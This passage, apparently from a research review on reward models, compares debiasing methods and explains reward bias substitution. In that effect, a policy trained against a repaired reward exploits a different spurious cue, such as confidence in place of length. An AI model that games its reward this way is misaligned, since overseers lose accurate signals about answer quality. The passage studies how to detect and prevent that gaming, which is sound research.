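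| Method | What changes | Must someone name the cue first? | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Weights of training pairs | Yes, in the editing rules | Hard accuracy up 8.7 and 4.6 points, Easy almost unchanged |
| PRISM | Training loss | Yes, with a measurement of each | Little correlation with listed cues, but a large gap between Easy and Hard |
| CausalRM | Training loss and architecture | No | Loses 1.7 points to a planted phrase instead of 11.4 |
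| SteerRM | Activations after training | Yes, with paired examples | Hard accuracy up 7.3 points, Easy down 5.1 |

Fine-grained labels share CausalRM's main attraction, which is that nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. Annotators can mark a factual error without knowing that the reward model favours long answers. But annotators need to know which flaws to look for, so the developer still has to list those flaws.

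### When one bias replaces another

Incomplete lists are especially risky when developers train a policy against the reward model. Removing one bias from a reward can lead the policy to exploit another, a problem Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the second bias. Suppose a policy's answers are long or short and hedged or confident, and long answers are usually hedged. All the answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.2 for long answers and 0.1 for confident ones. With β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal trained policy gives the following shares.

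| Answer | Before training | With both bonuses | Without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 48% | 22% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 33% | 15% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Short and confident | 40% | 18% | 58% |

Removing the length bonus reduces the share of long answers from 81% to 36%, as intended, but the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 73%. The length bonus had favoured hedged answers and so hid the effect of the confidence bonus.

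In their own experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the overconfidence and factual errors described earlier. The penalty didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who used only that test would have missed these problems.

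Lamparth and colleagues classify such repairs by their effect on the policy. A successful repair improves the true quality of the policy's answers without changing its use of other spurious features. In bias substitution, the policy's use of another spurious feature changes and quality stays the same or falls. In overcorrection, quality falls but the use of other spurious features doesn't change. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the trained policy can move to answers that the test set hardly covers.

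RM-Bench is a fixed test set, so the results for DynaCF, PRISM and SteerRM show how those reward models judge its answers, but not how a policy trained against them would behave. Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence on this because it checks the policy's final answers. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm success. They recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the repaired reward, then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

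The same argument applies to a list of flaw types. Suppose the list includes factual errors, irrelevance and missing information but omits unjustified confidence. A reward model trained to penalise the listed flaws may then favour confident answers, just as removing the length bonus did in the example. A test set labelled with the same list would have no category for the new problem. Adding more types makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

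Developers can look for missing failure types by having annotators judge answers from the trained policy and describe any flaw that doesn't fit the list, as Ghosh and colleagues did with hazards for Aegis 2.0. The new types will be rare at first, so their labels will have the problems described above for small categories.

### Combining flaw types with counterexamples

The methods that most convincingly reduce shortcuts train or edit a model using some contrast between the cue and the content. Failure-type labels don't provide that contrast by themselves, but they can help a network learn the features it needs to make use of the contrast. This is a reason to combine fine-grained labels with examples in which the cue points to the wrong verdict.

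The earlier length-cue calculation shows why they may work better together. In that calculation, length matched the verdict 95% of the time, so it outweighed a useful content feature whenever the two conflicted.

Suppose the dataset has 500 flawed and 500 sound answers, and a developer adds padded copies of 200 short flawed answers and shortened copies of 200 long sound ones. Length then matches the verdict in 950 of the 1,400 answers, or 68%, and its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.94 to log(950/450) = 0.75 in either direction. If the content feature is as informative in the edited answers as in the originals (2.08 when present, −1.50 when absent), it now outweighs length whenever the two conflict. Type labels can be used alongside the counterexamples, because they make the network more likely to learn the content feature.

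These edits need few new type labels, because a padded answer with a factual error still has the same error. Annotators only have to check that the padding doesn't add a flaw and that the shortened answers don't lose anything important. But edits work only for cues the developer knows about. For unknown cues, the developer can collect examples of each flaw type from several sources with different styles, so that no single style identifies the flaw. Types with few examples can share a broader label until there are enough examples to learn from.

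Zueva and colleagues' experiment with Russian hate speech comes closest to testing this combination. For their main model, the second task improved the bias measure only when the training data also included counterexamples. The gain was small, and the task's labels were for groups and topics instead of flaws.
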